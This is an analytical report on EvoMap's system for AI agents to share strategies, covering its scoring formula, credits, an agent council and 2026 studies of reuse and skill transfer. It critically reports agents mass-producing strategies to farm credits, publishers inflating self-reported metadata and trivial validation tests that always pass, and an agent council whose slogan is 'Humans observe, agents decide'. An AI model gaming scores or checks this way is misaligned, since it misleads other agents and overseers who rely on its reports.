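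The Hub therefore has to check for near-duplicates. According to EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism*, it scores how similar each new record is to existing ones in wording and meaning, from 0 to 1. It rejects a record that scores at least 0.95 against another agent's record, or at least 0.80 against one by the same agent. This keeps out spam but also discards useful evidence, because a second agent's independent discovery of the same repair is some reason to think it works. The stricter limit for an agent's own records would also seem to block small corrections to them, although EvoMap invites authors to publish improved versions.

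An agent uploads a Gene and its Capsule together. The Capsule qualifies for distribution only if the agent reports an outcome score of at least 0.7 and a change to at least one line in at least one file. Mintlify gives stricter limits for the client: no more than five files and 200 lines, and at least two successes in a row. These conditions suit code repairs, but an agent that has learned a better way to write product descriptions may not have changed any files, in which case it could publish its strategy only by reporting a change it didn't make.

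### How the Hub ranks a strategy

A newly published strategy is a *candidate*, which other agents can't find through an ordinary search. The Hub gives it a score called the GDI, from 0 to 100, and promotes it if the score is high enough. Promotion makes it visible. The score combines four sub-scores:

GDI = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness

- The *intrinsic* sub-score comes mostly from what the publisher reports about the strategy.
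- *Usage* counts fetches and the number of different agents fetching over the past 30 days, and successful runs over the past 90.
- The *social* sub-score covers votes, reviews, reproducibility and whether the published bundle is complete.
- *Freshness* halves about every 62 days unless another agent fetches, votes on or verifies the strategy.

GDI stands for different things in different sources. Most of EvoMap's documents use "Global Desirability Index", Ye and colleagues use "Genetic Desirability Index", and EvoMap's introduction to GEP uses "Genome Diversity Index". The last name is misleading because nothing in the formula measures diversity.

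The Hub promotes a strategy only if its GDI is at least 25. Suppose a strategy has an intrinsic sub-score of 80, no usage, no votes or other social points, and a freshness of 90, which it would have after about nine days without activity. Its GDI is

0.35 × 80 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × 90 = 28 + 13.5 = 41.5

The strategy is well above the threshold even though nobody has used it or voted for it. It must also meet five other conditions: an intrinsic sub-score of at least 40, a confidence of at least 0.5, at least one success, a publisher with a reputation of at least 30, and no majority of failed validation reports.

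The GDI threshold of 25 hardly matters for a new strategy. A strategy that only just meets the intrinsic minimum gets 14 points from that and 15 for being new, for a total of 29. The Hub uses a cautious lower estimate of the GDI for promotion, so the threshold may be a little harder to reach, but the intrinsic sub-score is still the main obstacle.

Ye and colleagues reproduce EvoMap's formula for it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

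I = ⅙ × [C + min(S/10, 1) + max(0, 1 − FL/1000) + min(T/5, 1) + min(ℓ/200, 1) + R/100]

C is the publisher's confidence, S is the number of successes in a row, F and L are the numbers of files and lines changed, T is the number of triggers, ℓ is the summary's length in characters, and R is the publisher's reputation. For the sample timeout fix from a new publisher, whose reputation starts at 50, the six parts are 0.85, 0.30, 0.99, 0.20, 0.285 and 0.50. Their average is 0.52, or 52 on the 100-point scale. If the fix also has full freshness but scores zero on everything else, its GDI is about 33, which is enough for promotion.

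The publisher supplies every part of this formula except R. If it padded the summary of the timeout fix from 57 characters to 200, the GDI would rise by about four points without any improvement to the fix. EvoMap's introduction to GEP describes the intrinsic sub-score as "code analysis, test coverage", but neither appears in the formula.

The freshness term is a weak defence against outdated strategies. If no agent ever uses the strategy in the first example, its freshness eventually falls to zero, but its GDI only drops to 28, which is still above the threshold. Freshness also depends on activity, which includes every fetch, so agents that keep fetching an outdated repair keep its score up. Rogers's copiers similarly spread outdated behaviour. Unlike the winner of the social learning tournament, the GDI doesn't discount old information faster when conditions change faster.

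Scores on the live Hub differ somewhat from the documented ones. Ye and colleagues estimated the weights from actual scores and got 0.35, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.10, with 1.38 points taken off the total. They caution that the social and freshness weights are hard to estimate, because almost no strategies had votes and most were less than a month old. With these weights, the strategy in the first example scores about 36 instead of 41.5 and still passes. The intrinsic sub-scores differ more. The researchers uploaded test records with the best possible values. Under the published formula, these should have had an intrinsic sub-score of about 0.91, but the Hub gave them 0.65. The Hub must therefore calculate this part differently, perhaps by discounting some of the reported values.

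### Fetching, adapting and reporting back

Another agent now hits the same timeout and asks the Hub for Capsules with a matching trigger. Evolver puts the records it fetches in a separate area, and an operator has to confirm that a record has been checked before Evolver moves it to the agent's own store. Evolver also rejects any Gene whose validation commands break the rules, and it doesn't let a fetched Gene overwrite a local one with the same name.

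The second agent then has to fit the repair to its own program. Its request may be in a different file or use a different library, and the Capsule's environment field shows whether the original ran on another kind of machine. The agent makes the change and runs the Gene's validation commands again. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, an agent extends a Capsule so that it also retries when a service returns a "temporarily unavailable" error. This produces a new Capsule with its own identifier, which the agent can publish as a *fork* of the first.

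Finally, the agent can report the outcome to the Hub. The sample report in EvoMap's guide gives the strategy's identifier, whether it passed and what kind of machine ran it. A reported failure therefore doesn't show whether the strategy was bad or the second agent adapted it badly, which the publisher would need to know to fix the problem.

Every Evolver client connected to the network acts as a validator by default, so the Hub also gets results from agents that didn't choose to fetch the strategy. Each client checks for work about once a minute, takes up to two tasks at a time, runs the validation commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and sends back the results. Owners can switch validation off.

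Independent validators run tests that the publisher wrote, so their agreement shows only that a Gene passes those tests. If a Gene's only test prints the word "ok", every validator will report a pass, whether or not the Gene works. Ye and colleagues found that most Genes had no validation commands or only trivial ones.

### Credits, reputation and bounties

EvoMap pays agents in credits, which they spend on publishing and fetching. In the scheme that Ye and colleagues describe, a new agent gets 200 credits. It earns 20 each time the Hub promotes one of its strategies and 10 to 30 for a validation report. When another agent fetches a strategy, the payment depends on its GDI:

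| GDI | Credits per fetch |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | 0 |
| 21–40 | 2 |
| 41–60 | 5 |
| 61–80 | 8 |
| Above 80 | 12 |

The sample timeout fix, with a GDI of 33, earns 2 credits per fetch, so promotion alone is worth as much as ten fetches. An agent may therefore earn more credits by publishing many mediocre strategies than by improving one, and Ye and colleagues report that agents did mass-produce them. To counter this, EvoMap multiplies the publishing fee by 0.5 to 5, depending on the quality of what the agent published over the previous 30 days. EvoMap's *Glossary* calls this a carbon tax. But if EvoMap measures quality by the same scores, an agent that inflates its scores also pays a lower fee.

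Reputation, which is scored from 0 to 100, depends more on use by others. Part of the score counts confidence only when other agents have adopted the work. According to EvoMap's *Reputation System*, a strategy with a claimed confidence of 0.95 adds nothing to this part if no other agent has fetched it, whereas the same claim would count in full towards the GDI. Reputation also includes a maturity factor that reaches its maximum only after 30 publications, which again favours agents that publish a lot.

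A bounty starts when a person posts a problem with a reward. An agent claims the task, solves it, publishes the solution as a Capsule and marks the task as complete. If several agents submit solutions, the winner depends on a mix of an assessment by Google's Gemini model, the GDI, past performance and votes. EvoMap takes 15 per cent. An agent can propose splitting a large task into two to ten parts. The proposer gets 5 per cent of the reward, the agents that solve the parts share 85 per cent, and the agent that combines the results gets 10 per cent.

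Agents can do all this unsupervised, but only if the owner allows it. Evolver accepts work from the network when the owner turns on one setting on the agent's computer and another on EvoMap's website.

Bounties fit EvoMap's argument better than payments for promotion do, because someone has at least said they need the answer. But a bounty rewards solving that person's problem, and the solution may be so specific that nobody else needs it.

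### Revocation and the agent council

If the agent that published the timeout fix finds a mistake in it, the agent can send the Hub a revocation with a reason, such as a better version being available. The Hub then stops offering the fix but keeps the record, because agents can't delete what they have uploaded. The Hub also keeps records of which agents have fetched copies, which Evolver can use to restore an agent's past purchases. EvoMap could use those records to warn every agent that had fetched a bad strategy, but GEP's basic messages (register, publish, fetch, report, decide and revoke) don't include a recall notice.

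EvoMap's administrators rule on individual strategies, while a council of five to nine agents handles larger projects. EvoMap's *Autonomous AI Governance* sums up the council's role with the slogan "Humans observe, agents decide". About 60 per cent of the council's members are the agents with the highest reputations, and the rest are chosen at random. Any agent with a reputation of at least 30 and an advanced model can make a proposal.

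According to EvoMap's *Council*, another member must second the proposal within 30 minutes, although a different EvoMap document allows only five. Members then assess it independently, criticise it and suggest amendments, vote, and combine the results into a decision. The proposal passes if at least 60 per cent vote in favour and fails if at least half vote against. Any other result sends it back for revision. Agents outside the council can also vote, but their votes count half as much. If none of them vote, three members of a five-agent council can approve a project.

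After approval, the system automatically creates a public code repository for the project, divides the work into tasks and sends them to agents. It also merges any code changes the council approves. EvoMap says its agents built one such project, a program that collects data on human welfare, under the council's supervision. EvoMap's administrators keep an emergency veto, so people still have the final say if they notice a problem in time.

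The entry requirements are easy to meet. New agents start with a reputation of 50, which exceeds the minimum for proposing, for voting and for joining the detailed discussion, which requires 40. Agents also report their own model to the Hub, so an owner could register many new agents and name an advanced model for each. Reserving most seats for agents with high reputations offers some protection, as long as reputation is hard to fake.

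### Rotifer and DelftClaw

Rotifer Protocol, another open-source framework, passes on working code, whereas GEP passes on descriptions that the receiving model has to turn into code. Rotifer's "genes" are program modules that run as WebAssembly, a compact code format that can run in a sandbox. Under Rotifer's *Gene Standard*, each gene declares the kind of task it does, the form of its inputs and outputs, its version and the permissions it needs. This gives Rotifer's genes an interface, which GEP's Genes lack. Rotifer can also combine genes in sequence, in parallel or with one as a fallback for another.

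Rotifer genes for the same kind of task compete in what the project calls an Arena. To enter, a gene needs a safety score of at least 0.7. The ranking then depends only on a fitness formula, with no human votes:

F(g) = [S_r × ln(1 + C_util) × (1 + R_rob)] / [L × Resource_Cost]

Judging by their names, S_r is the gene's success rate, C_util is how much agents use it, R_rob is its robustness, and L is its latency, or how long it takes to run. Suppose a gene succeeds 90 per cent of the time, has a use count of 100 and a robustness of 0.5, takes two seconds to run and consumes one unit of resources. Its fitness is 0.9 × 4.62 × 1.5 / 2, or about 3.1. Doubling its use raises the logarithm only from 4.62 to 5.30, so popularity has a limited effect.

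Unlike the GDI, Rotifer's formula multiplies its terms, so a gene with no use has a fitness of zero, however good its other numbers are. A strategy on EvoMap with no use and no social points can still score up to 50. Rotifer also takes its numbers from running the code, which makes them harder to invent than numbers a publisher reports. But the formula rewards speed too much for some jobs. If everything else is equal, a gene that succeeds half the time in half a second gets twice the fitness of one that always succeeds in two seconds. That might be fine for a search tool but terrible for a tool that transfers money.

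The formula may not be final, because another version of Rotifer Protocol's *Gene Standard* adds weighted measures such as performance instead of multiplying them. In that version, a gene's good result on one measure could offset a poor result on another.

DelftClaw has no central server. Agents share a written protocol, and each agent compiles it into its own code. There is no Hub that could fail or rank strategies by a flawed score, but there is also no central place to revoke a bad protocol. Two agents that compile the same text may also produce programs that behave differently.

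## What agents did on EvoMap, February to March 2026

Ye and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) conducted the first large study of how agents use GEP. They collected the Hub's public records over 47 days, from 11 February to 30 March 2026, starting ten days after Evolver's first release. Their dataset has 799,389 Genes, 792,481 Capsules and 128,054 agents. It also has 92,414 bounties, for which agents made 123,246 submissions.

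The Hub held almost exactly one Gene for each Capsule. In GEP's design, one Gene, such as a general method for handling timeouts, guides many Capsules. But agents seem to have written a new Gene for nearly every solution, so most Genes probably described a single job.

The dataset has only 95 EvolutionEvents, about one for every 8,300 Capsules. Ye and colleagues describe an upload as a bundle of all three kinds of record, but don't explain why there are so few events. This may be partly because events are optional, but EvoMap offers a higher GDI to agents that include one, and agents that publish for credits should want that bonus. The Hub may also store most events inside the bundles they came with. The dataset has a separate field for events attached to a bundle, so the 95 could be only those that the Hub lists as separate records.

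### Used and unused strategies

Agents fetched only 2 per cent of the Genes and Capsules, but they reused 97 per cent of the Capsules they fetched. At these rates, agents would have fetched about 20 of every 1,000 Capsules and reused 19 of those. The reuse rate doesn't show whether the other 980 were useful, because no agent tried them.

The 97 per cent figure is also weaker than it sounds, because it is a share of Capsules, not attempts. A Capsule that 500 agents fetched and one agent reused counts the same as one that worked every time. Ye and colleagues define reuse as successfully applying a fetched record to a problem. But they took their numbers from a counter on the Hub that EvoMap defines as first-time reuse by distinct agents, with no mention of success.

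The undated example figures in EvoMap's *Homepage Data Explained* look much better. They include 15.7 million fetches and a search hit rate of 95.96 per cent. But a search counts as a hit if it returns at least one result, even if the agent ignores it. EvoMap also counts each hit as saving 8,000 tokens, as part of its estimate that the network has saved 78 billion.

Millions of fetches are consistent with the study's findings because a few records received most of them. The fetched records averaged several hundred fetches each, but a Capsule with three fetches was in the 99th percentile. Roughly half of the fetched Capsules therefore had three fetches or fewer.

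To find out why agents ignored the rest, Ye and colleagues grouped the records by topic, using embeddings of their summaries. They found 4,361 groups of at least 50 records, but 59 per cent of records fitted into no group. The researchers attribute the low reuse to these ungrouped records, since a very specific solution has few possible users. But agents fetched an even smaller share of the grouped records, on average 0.31 per cent, probably because too many of them did the same job and an agent with a timeout, for example, needs only one fix.

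Fetching also varied by subject. The groups with the most fetched records all dealt with optimisation and refinement, while the groups with the most unfetched records mainly dealt with generating content for a particular task.

Some records had little chance of being reused. A quarter were still hidden because the Hub hadn't promoted them, and 73 per cent were less than 30 days old when the study ended. A longer study would probably find somewhat more reuse. Users also complained that they couldn't reach the Hub, and one claimed in an angry post that it was down for 20 hours a day. The post isn't a measurement, but agents couldn't fetch records while the Hub was offline.

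### The advantage of arriving early

Among the fetched records that belonged to a topic group, 92.8 per cent were older than at least 90 per cent of the others in their group. Ye and colleagues caution that older records had more time to be fetched.

A simple calculation suggests that time alone can't explain such a large advantage. If records on a topic appeared at a steady rate, and each had the same small chance of first being fetched on any given day, the oldest tenth would make up 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the fetched records. The network's growth would raise that share, but probably not to anywhere near 92.8 per cent.

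Early records had other advantages, even when they were no better than later ones. The first timeout fix on the Hub was initially the only one, so an agent that wanted one had to fetch it. Each fetch raised its usage sub-score, which moved it up the rankings and made the next fetch more likely.

The study found that fetched records tended to have higher intrinsic sub-scores, but publishers supply most of the numbers behind those scores. Calculating the selection term in the Price equation would have required a measure of quality that didn't come from publishers, such as the results of running a sample of Capsules to see whether they worked. So the data show that selection on EvoMap was strong, but not whether it favoured good strategies.

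In the social learning tournament, copying worked well because agents performed the best behaviour they knew. On EvoMap, an agent can earn credits for publishing a strategy it has no further use for, so a record's presence on the Hub is much weaker evidence that the strategy is good.

### Promotion, credits and bounties

The Hub promoted 75 per cent of records, which is within the 70 to 90 per cent range that EvoMap considers healthy. Ye and colleagues think such a high rate alongside so little reuse suggests that the filter is flawed. The rate alone doesn't show whether they are right, because a high rate would be fine if most records were good.

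The top 10 per cent of agents held 82.1 per cent of the promoted records, and only 19 per cent of agents had published anything that another agent fetched. It isn't entirely clear which agents these shares cover. The study also gives an average of 228 promoted assets per agent. For all 128,054 agents, that would come to 29 million assets, far more than the Hub contained, so the average must describe a much smaller group of active publishers.

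Ye and colleagues conclude that agents earned most of their credits by publishing repeatedly rather than from reuse. By their averages, though, fetches may have paid about as much in total as promotions. For every 100 records, the Hub promoted 75, which paid 1,500 credits at 20 each. Agents fetched only two of the 100, about 250 to 650 times each, which paid 1,000 to 2,600 credits at 2 per fetch. But the fetch income went to the owners of a few popular records, so for most agents promotion was the only dependable source of credits.

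Some users treated it that way. One described farming credits with two AIs, the first to claim tasks and produce solutions and the second to review and publish them. The researchers found this post and others like it by reading roughly 500 messages in an online community, so they can't say how common the practice was. These credits may be hard to turn into money. EvoMap's *Credits & Billing Explained* lists marketplace sales and bounties as sources of credits that verified creators can withdraw, but it doesn't mention credits earned from promotions.

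Bounties should be a better guide to what people need. Agents resolved only 18 per cent of them, and the top 10 per cent of agents earned 74 per cent of the rewards. Reward size made some difference. Among bounties that offered credits, the median reward was 80 credits for resolved bounties and 50 for unresolved ones. Novelty didn't seem to matter, since about half of the resolved bounties had titles very similar to an unresolved bounty's.

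EvoMap's entry rules may explain part of this. An agent needs a reputation of 65 to claim a bounty worth 10 credits or more, and new agents start at 50. If that rule applied at the time, most agents couldn't compete for most of the paid work.

Winning submissions had a median GDI of 38.7, compared with 35.5 for the others. Ye and colleagues suggest that the GDI may therefore reflect real problem-solving ability. But EvoMap uses the GDI to help choose the winners, so winning submissions would tend to score higher even if the GDI measured nothing useful.

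### A score without votes or use

The GDI's intrinsic part determined most of the ranking, although it counts for only 35 per cent of the score, and five of its six inputs come from the publisher. For most records, the other parts had almost nothing to measure. Ninety-nine per cent of records had a usage sub-score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99 per cent had no votes. Freshness varied a little, but its half-life is 62 days, so a month-old record loses only about 4 points.

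Two new timeout fixes that nobody has fetched or voted on differ in GDI only because of their intrinsic sub-scores. If one has a sub-score of 60 and the other 40, their GDIs differ by 0.35 × 20, or 7 points. The differences between the researchers' own test uploads also came entirely from the intrinsic part, because every upload received about 17.5 points from the rest of the formula.

EvoMap responds to the concern that its review standards might be biased by arguing that the GDI is only the first filter, and that votes and use can later correct a mistaken score. This defence would be reasonable if agents voted on records and used them, but 99 per cent of records have no votes and 98 per cent have never been fetched, so the correction could reach very few of them. Agents are also less likely to see a strategy that starts with a low score, so a good one may never get the use that would prove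 its worth.

### Better-looking metadata

Ye and colleagues tested how far a publisher could raise a score by changing what it reported about a strategy. They published records from new agents, about 30 for each set of reported values, and labelled the records as tests. The content came from abstracts of academic papers, so none of the records solved a technical problem.

| Reported values | GDI | Percentile among promoted Capsules |
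|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| Median, with a success streak of 4 | 35.4 | 46.8 |
| Median, with a success streak of 323 | 38.6 | 65.0 |
| Most favourable | 40.2 | 75.3 |

In the main comparison, changing a record's values from median to the most favourable raised its GDI by only 1.6 points, but scores were so close together that this moved it from the 65th to the 75th percentile of promoted Capsules. The more serious problem is that text with no solution outranked most of the Hub's promoted Capsules even with median values.

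The gain may be larger than the reported 10 percentile points. The main comparison uses a median success streak of 323, but a second analysis in the same study puts the median at 4. If 4 is right, the typical record starts at the 47th percentile, and favourable values raise it by 28 percentile points.

Established publishers might gain even more. EvoMap discounts what agents report about their own work according to their reputation, counting 65 per cent of the value for a new agent and all of it for an agent with a reputation of at least 70. The published formula gives the best test records 0.91. The discount would lower this to about 0.62, close to the 0.65 that the Hub gave them, so it was probably in force and limited what the researchers' new accounts could achieve.

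Under EvoMap's published rules, the Hub should not have promoted the least favourable records in the test, which listed low confidence and no successes. But Ye and colleagues report reading the scores after promotion. Either the Hub didn't enforce its rules, or some of these records were still candidates.

The test shows that publishers could inflate their scores, but it doesn't show that many did. Only six promoted Capsules on the network had the full set of most favourable values, and some of their publishers may have reported those values honestly. The researchers also didn't measure whether better scores led to more fetches of the test records.

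### Validation commands

A Gene's validation commands are supposed to show other agents that its solution works. Ye and colleagues sorted the Genes in two stages by whether their commands could show this.

In the first stage, a program searched each command for patterns that make it always pass, such as printing "ok", checking which version of a program is installed, or checking that 1 equals 1. The researchers had compiled these patterns after reading 1,000 commands. They called a Gene's validation trivial only if all its commands were trivial, so the first stage should rarely mislabel a meaningful validation as trivial.

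In the second stage, the researchers ran the commands that remained unclear in an isolated container that had the software for running JavaScript but not the Capsule. A real test of the timeout fix should fail there because the fix is missing. If the commands passed anyway, the researchers counted them as trivial.

They found that 66.0 per cent of Genes had no validation commands, 18.2 per cent had only trivial ones and 15.8 per cent had legitimate ones. More than half of the Genes with validation commands therefore had only trivial ones. The first stage caught most of these trivial cases (16.0 per cent of all Genes), and the second caught the rest (2.2 per cent).

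The 15.8 per cent is an upper limit. A command may fail without the Capsule because it needs the solution, but it may also fail because it is badly written or needs some other missing file. Even a test that depends on the Capsule may check very little.

Ye and colleagues sometimes overstate this result. They write in the abstract that more than 84 per cent of approved assets bypass checks with vacuous tests, and in the conclusion that 84 per cent of agents do. But they measured only Genes, and most of the 84 per cent had no test at all. A missing test does not prove an attempt to cheat. The researchers describe validation commands as mandatory, but EvoMap's integration guide lists them as optional, and the Hub evidently accepted Genes without any. The JavaScript commands that the client allows are also little help in checking a strategy for writing product descriptions. Whatever the reason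 for a missing test, the receiving agent has no evidence that the strategy works.

### Repairs and later changes

The researchers propose two simple fixes. The Hub could check the reported size of a change against Git's record, and it could have the validation commands run independently instead of relying on the publisher's claims.

The first repair would address the reported size of the change, which was the input that mattered most in the test. When the researchers made only that input unfavourable, the GDI of the best records dropped from 40.2 to 36.0. But agents don't have to upload their full history of changes, and many owners may not want to share it. Even an accurate count of changed lines doesn't show whether the change works.

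Running the commands independently would expose publishers who falsely report a pass, but not those whose tests are trivial. The study's second stage suggests a stricter rule, in which the Hub runs each test without the Capsule and then with it, and accepts the strategy only if the first run fails and the second succeeds. A test that only prints a word would pass both times and be rejected, but a publisher could still write a narrow test that meets the rule.

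EvoMap could also award fewer credits for promotion and more for use, which would address the complaint that agents earn credits for strategies nobody wants. But most fetches already go to early records, so the owners of those records would collect most of the credits, and an owner with several agents could have them fetch one another's work to earn more.

EvoMap began introducing independent checks before the study came out in May. According to EvoMap's *Releases*, a test version of Evolver on 18 April was the first to let agents act as validators, so that the Hub could promote strategies by consensus. Owners initially had to opt in, but EvoMap has since turned it on by default. This resembles the second repair and has the same weakness if most Genes still have no real test. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since March.

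EvoMap doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the study. In Evolver's documentation, it promotes its own paper on Genes but doesn't mention the study. A later change addresses a related problem, strategies that agents publish but can't retrieve from the Hub. According to EvoMap's *Releases* (2026), the client in a version from 16 May looks up a sample of its published records to confirm that the Hub returns them. It looks them up by identifier, so it can detect a lost record but not one that other agents would never find by searching.

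## Whether inherited strategies help the agents that receive them, 2026

To test whether inherited strategies help, researchers ran many experiments in 2026 that gave a model the same tasks with and without a strategy. The strategy greatly improved performance in some experiments and reduced it in others. A strategy that helped one model often had no effect on another or made it perform worse. The Hub's records can't be used to tell whether a fetched strategy improved an agent's work, because nobody knows how the agent would have done without it.

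### EvoMap's experiments with Genes

In EvoMap's own study, Wang and colleagues gave two Gemini models 45 scientific programming tasks, such as finding the aftershocks in an earthquake catalogue. The model wrote one Python program per task, and its score was the share of automatic checks that the program passed. It received either no advice, a Gene of about 230 tokens, or a skill of about 2,500 tokens based on the same experience. The researchers also tried incomplete, faulty and combined Genes. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

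| Advice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Skill | 50.7 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Gene | 59.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Gene, keywords only | 57.9 | 49.1 | 53.5 |
| Gene with an outdated method | 59.9 | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| Gene with the wrong algorithm | 49.6 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Gene from the wrong field | 52.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 |
| Two complementary Genes | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
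| Three complementary Genes | 54.5 | 46.2 | 50.4 |
| Two conflicting Genes | 57.1 | 49.4 | 53.2 |

In EvoMap's headline result, Genes raised the average score by 3.0 points, while skills lowered it by 1.1. But the stronger model, Pro, gained nothing from Genes and lost more than 9 points with skills. The average gain from Genes came entirely from Flash Lite, which scored slightly higher with the long skills than with Genes.

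A Gene with the wrong algorithm lowered Pro's score by more than 10 points, so a bad strategy can make a capable model do badly on work it would have done well by itself. Flash Lite, however, scored 47.9 with the wrong algorithm and 48.2 with the right one, both well above its score without advice, so most of its gain probably doesn't come from the strategy. It may come from the keywords, or simply from having extra instructions.

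Combining two Genes that were supposed to complement each other also lowered the average score, to 44.9 per cent, 6.1 points below the average without advice. The whole drop came from Pro, which lost 14.6 points, while Flash Lite still gained 2.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that several partly relevant strategies compete for the model's attention. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why three complementary Genes did better than two, or why two conflicting Genes did better still.

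Chance may explain some of this. The 4,590 trials cover 51 conditions, with only one attempt per task and model in each. Pro's score without advice is 60.1 here but 57.9 elsewhere in the study. If the effect of a Gene typically varies by 30 points from task to task, the average of 90 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the gain that EvoMap reports. The outdated method's average, the best in the table, is just as uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that an old method can still frame a problem well, but I would need to see the experiment repeated before relying on that.

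The comparison between Genes and skills is also not fully equal, because the prompt told the model to treat a Gene as "directional guidance" but to follow a skill's instructions carefully. Pro may therefore have ignored poor Genes but followed poor skills. Brevity also accounts for much of the gap, since the average rose to between 51.5 and 52.0 per cent when the researchers cut parts of the skill to about 230 tokens.

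The most useful format in the study was a short list of mistakes to avoid. In a separate comparison, such warnings alone raised the average from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. A strategy alone raised it to 52.3 per cent, and the two together raised it to no more than 51.8 per cent. Here too, only Flash Lite benefited.

### What the CritPt scores measure

EvoMap's most impressive results come from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Wang and colleagues ran Evolver with the OpenClaw agent program and let each of two versions develop its Genes for about two days. The February version scored 18.57 per cent, compared with 9.1 for its underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro. The March version scored 27.14 per cent, compared with 17.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 70 problems, each gain is about seven more correct answers.

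These comparisons are between a bare model and a whole agent, which had software around it and two days of preparation. The researchers don't report how the same agent did without Genes, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the Genes rather than the rest of the system.

The scores are even weaker evidence about inheritance between agents, because the agents mostly used lessons from their own runs or from papers written by people, not from other agents. The February version mainly turned its own failures into Genes, such as a routine for diagnosing an error, making the smallest reversible change and testing it. The March version chose Genes 210 times, or three per problem. Of these choices, 148 were Genes made from arXiv papers, 44 came from the agent's earlier runs and 18 were built in.

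Some of the paper-based Genes also seem to have little to do with physics. One, labelled general quantum reasoning, summarises a method for improving prompts with a library of past experience. Among the Genes from the agent's own runs, the one chosen most often was much more practical. Its steps were to list the constraints on a quantum system, work out coefficients that satisfy them, and check the result.

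### Skills by people and skills by models

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of skills. They collected 87 tasks in eight fields, each with skills chosen by people and automatic tests of the result. A skill had to cover a class of problems and couldn't contain the answer to the task, and the instructions didn't tell the agent which skill to use. They tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, each of which attempted every task three times with skills and three times without.

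The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The average probably overstates how much skills help with ordinary work, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillBuffBench* that agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks.

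SkillsBench's results for individual models are almost the reverse of EvoMap's. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 19.0 points from skills in one agent program and 24.8 in another, while Flash Lite gained 4.1. One likely reason is that SkillsBench's agents could open a skill when they needed it, run its scripts and correct their work, whereas the model in EvoMap's experiment received the whole package at once and had to answer with a single program. The tasks and skills also differed, so the two studies don't show how much each difference matters.

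Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills before starting a task. This lowered the pass rate by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with no skills. The human-chosen skills had raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same three set-ups. The agents' records suggest three causes: agents didn't find the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence.

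The first version of *SkillsBench*, from February, found no benefit on average from self-written skills, so the newer result is worse. But *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark's tasks, skills and environments have changed between versions, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the skills reflected the model's existing assumptions rather than experience with the task. The results therefore don't show that agents are unable to write useful skills. A strategy that another agent has worked out and tested contains information that the receiver may lack.

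Model-written skills did better on another benchmark. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a set of 382 office and technical tasks. For each of 22 subjects, such as spreadsheets or databases, the researchers prepared one handcrafted skill adapted from public sources and another that a strong model had drafted as a general reference. Of the 13 models tested, 12 completed more tasks with the model-written skills than with the handcrafted ones. The gains over no skill were small, though, at about 2.7 points on average.

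### Why a strong agent's skill can fail a weak one

People often write and test a skill with an expensive model, then want to use it with a cheaper one. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with public skills that already helped a strong agent. In six of eight set-ups, a weaker agent did worse with the skill than without it.

They attribute this to skills leaving out steps that a strong agent takes anyway. For example, a strong agent editing a spreadsheet may inspect the file first and reopen it afterwards to check the cells it changed, even if the skill mentions neither step. In one case, the weaker agent recalculated the spreadsheet, saw no error messages and stopped.

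The researchers repair the skill by comparing how the two agents work:

1. Both agents attempt the same training tasks with the skill. The researchers keep only tasks that the strong agent can solve.
2. A model turns each record into a list of steps and labels each step by its role, such as preparing, acting or checking.
3. It compares the two lists and looks for steps that the weak agent skipped, did badly, did in the wrong order or shouldn't have taken.
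4. Another model edits the skill to deal with problems that recur. It might add a compulsory check or forbid a tempting mistake.
5. The weak agent tries again with the new version. After up to six rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best on separate validation tasks.

To measure how far apart the two procedures are, Lan and colleagues match up their steps in order. A matched pair costs nothing if the role and the specific step agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the specific step agrees, and 1 if neither does. Each unmatched step also costs 1. If the lists have m and n steps, the distance is

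D = (lowest total cost of matching the lists) / (m + n)

In their example, each agent takes five steps and the cheapest match costs 4, so D is 0.4.

The adapted skills had the highest pass rate for every weak agent:

| Tasks and weak agent | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
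| Spreadsheets, Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Treasury documents, GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Treasury documents, GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| Data analysis, GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
| Data analysis, GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Data analysis, Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

Much of the adapted skill's improvement over the original comes from undoing the harm the original did. Compared with no skill, the adapted version gained at most 33 points, with a median gain of only 5. On the Treasury documents, GPT-4.1 mini got one more answer out of 70 correct with the adapted skill than with no skill.

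The missing steps are probably only part of the explanation. With the original spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4 mini's procedure moved much closer to the strong agent's (the distance fell from 0.227 to 0.111), but the model's pass rate dropped by 8.5 points. An agent can follow the outline of a good procedure and still carry out the steps badly. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a skill does little for a model that cannot do the work.

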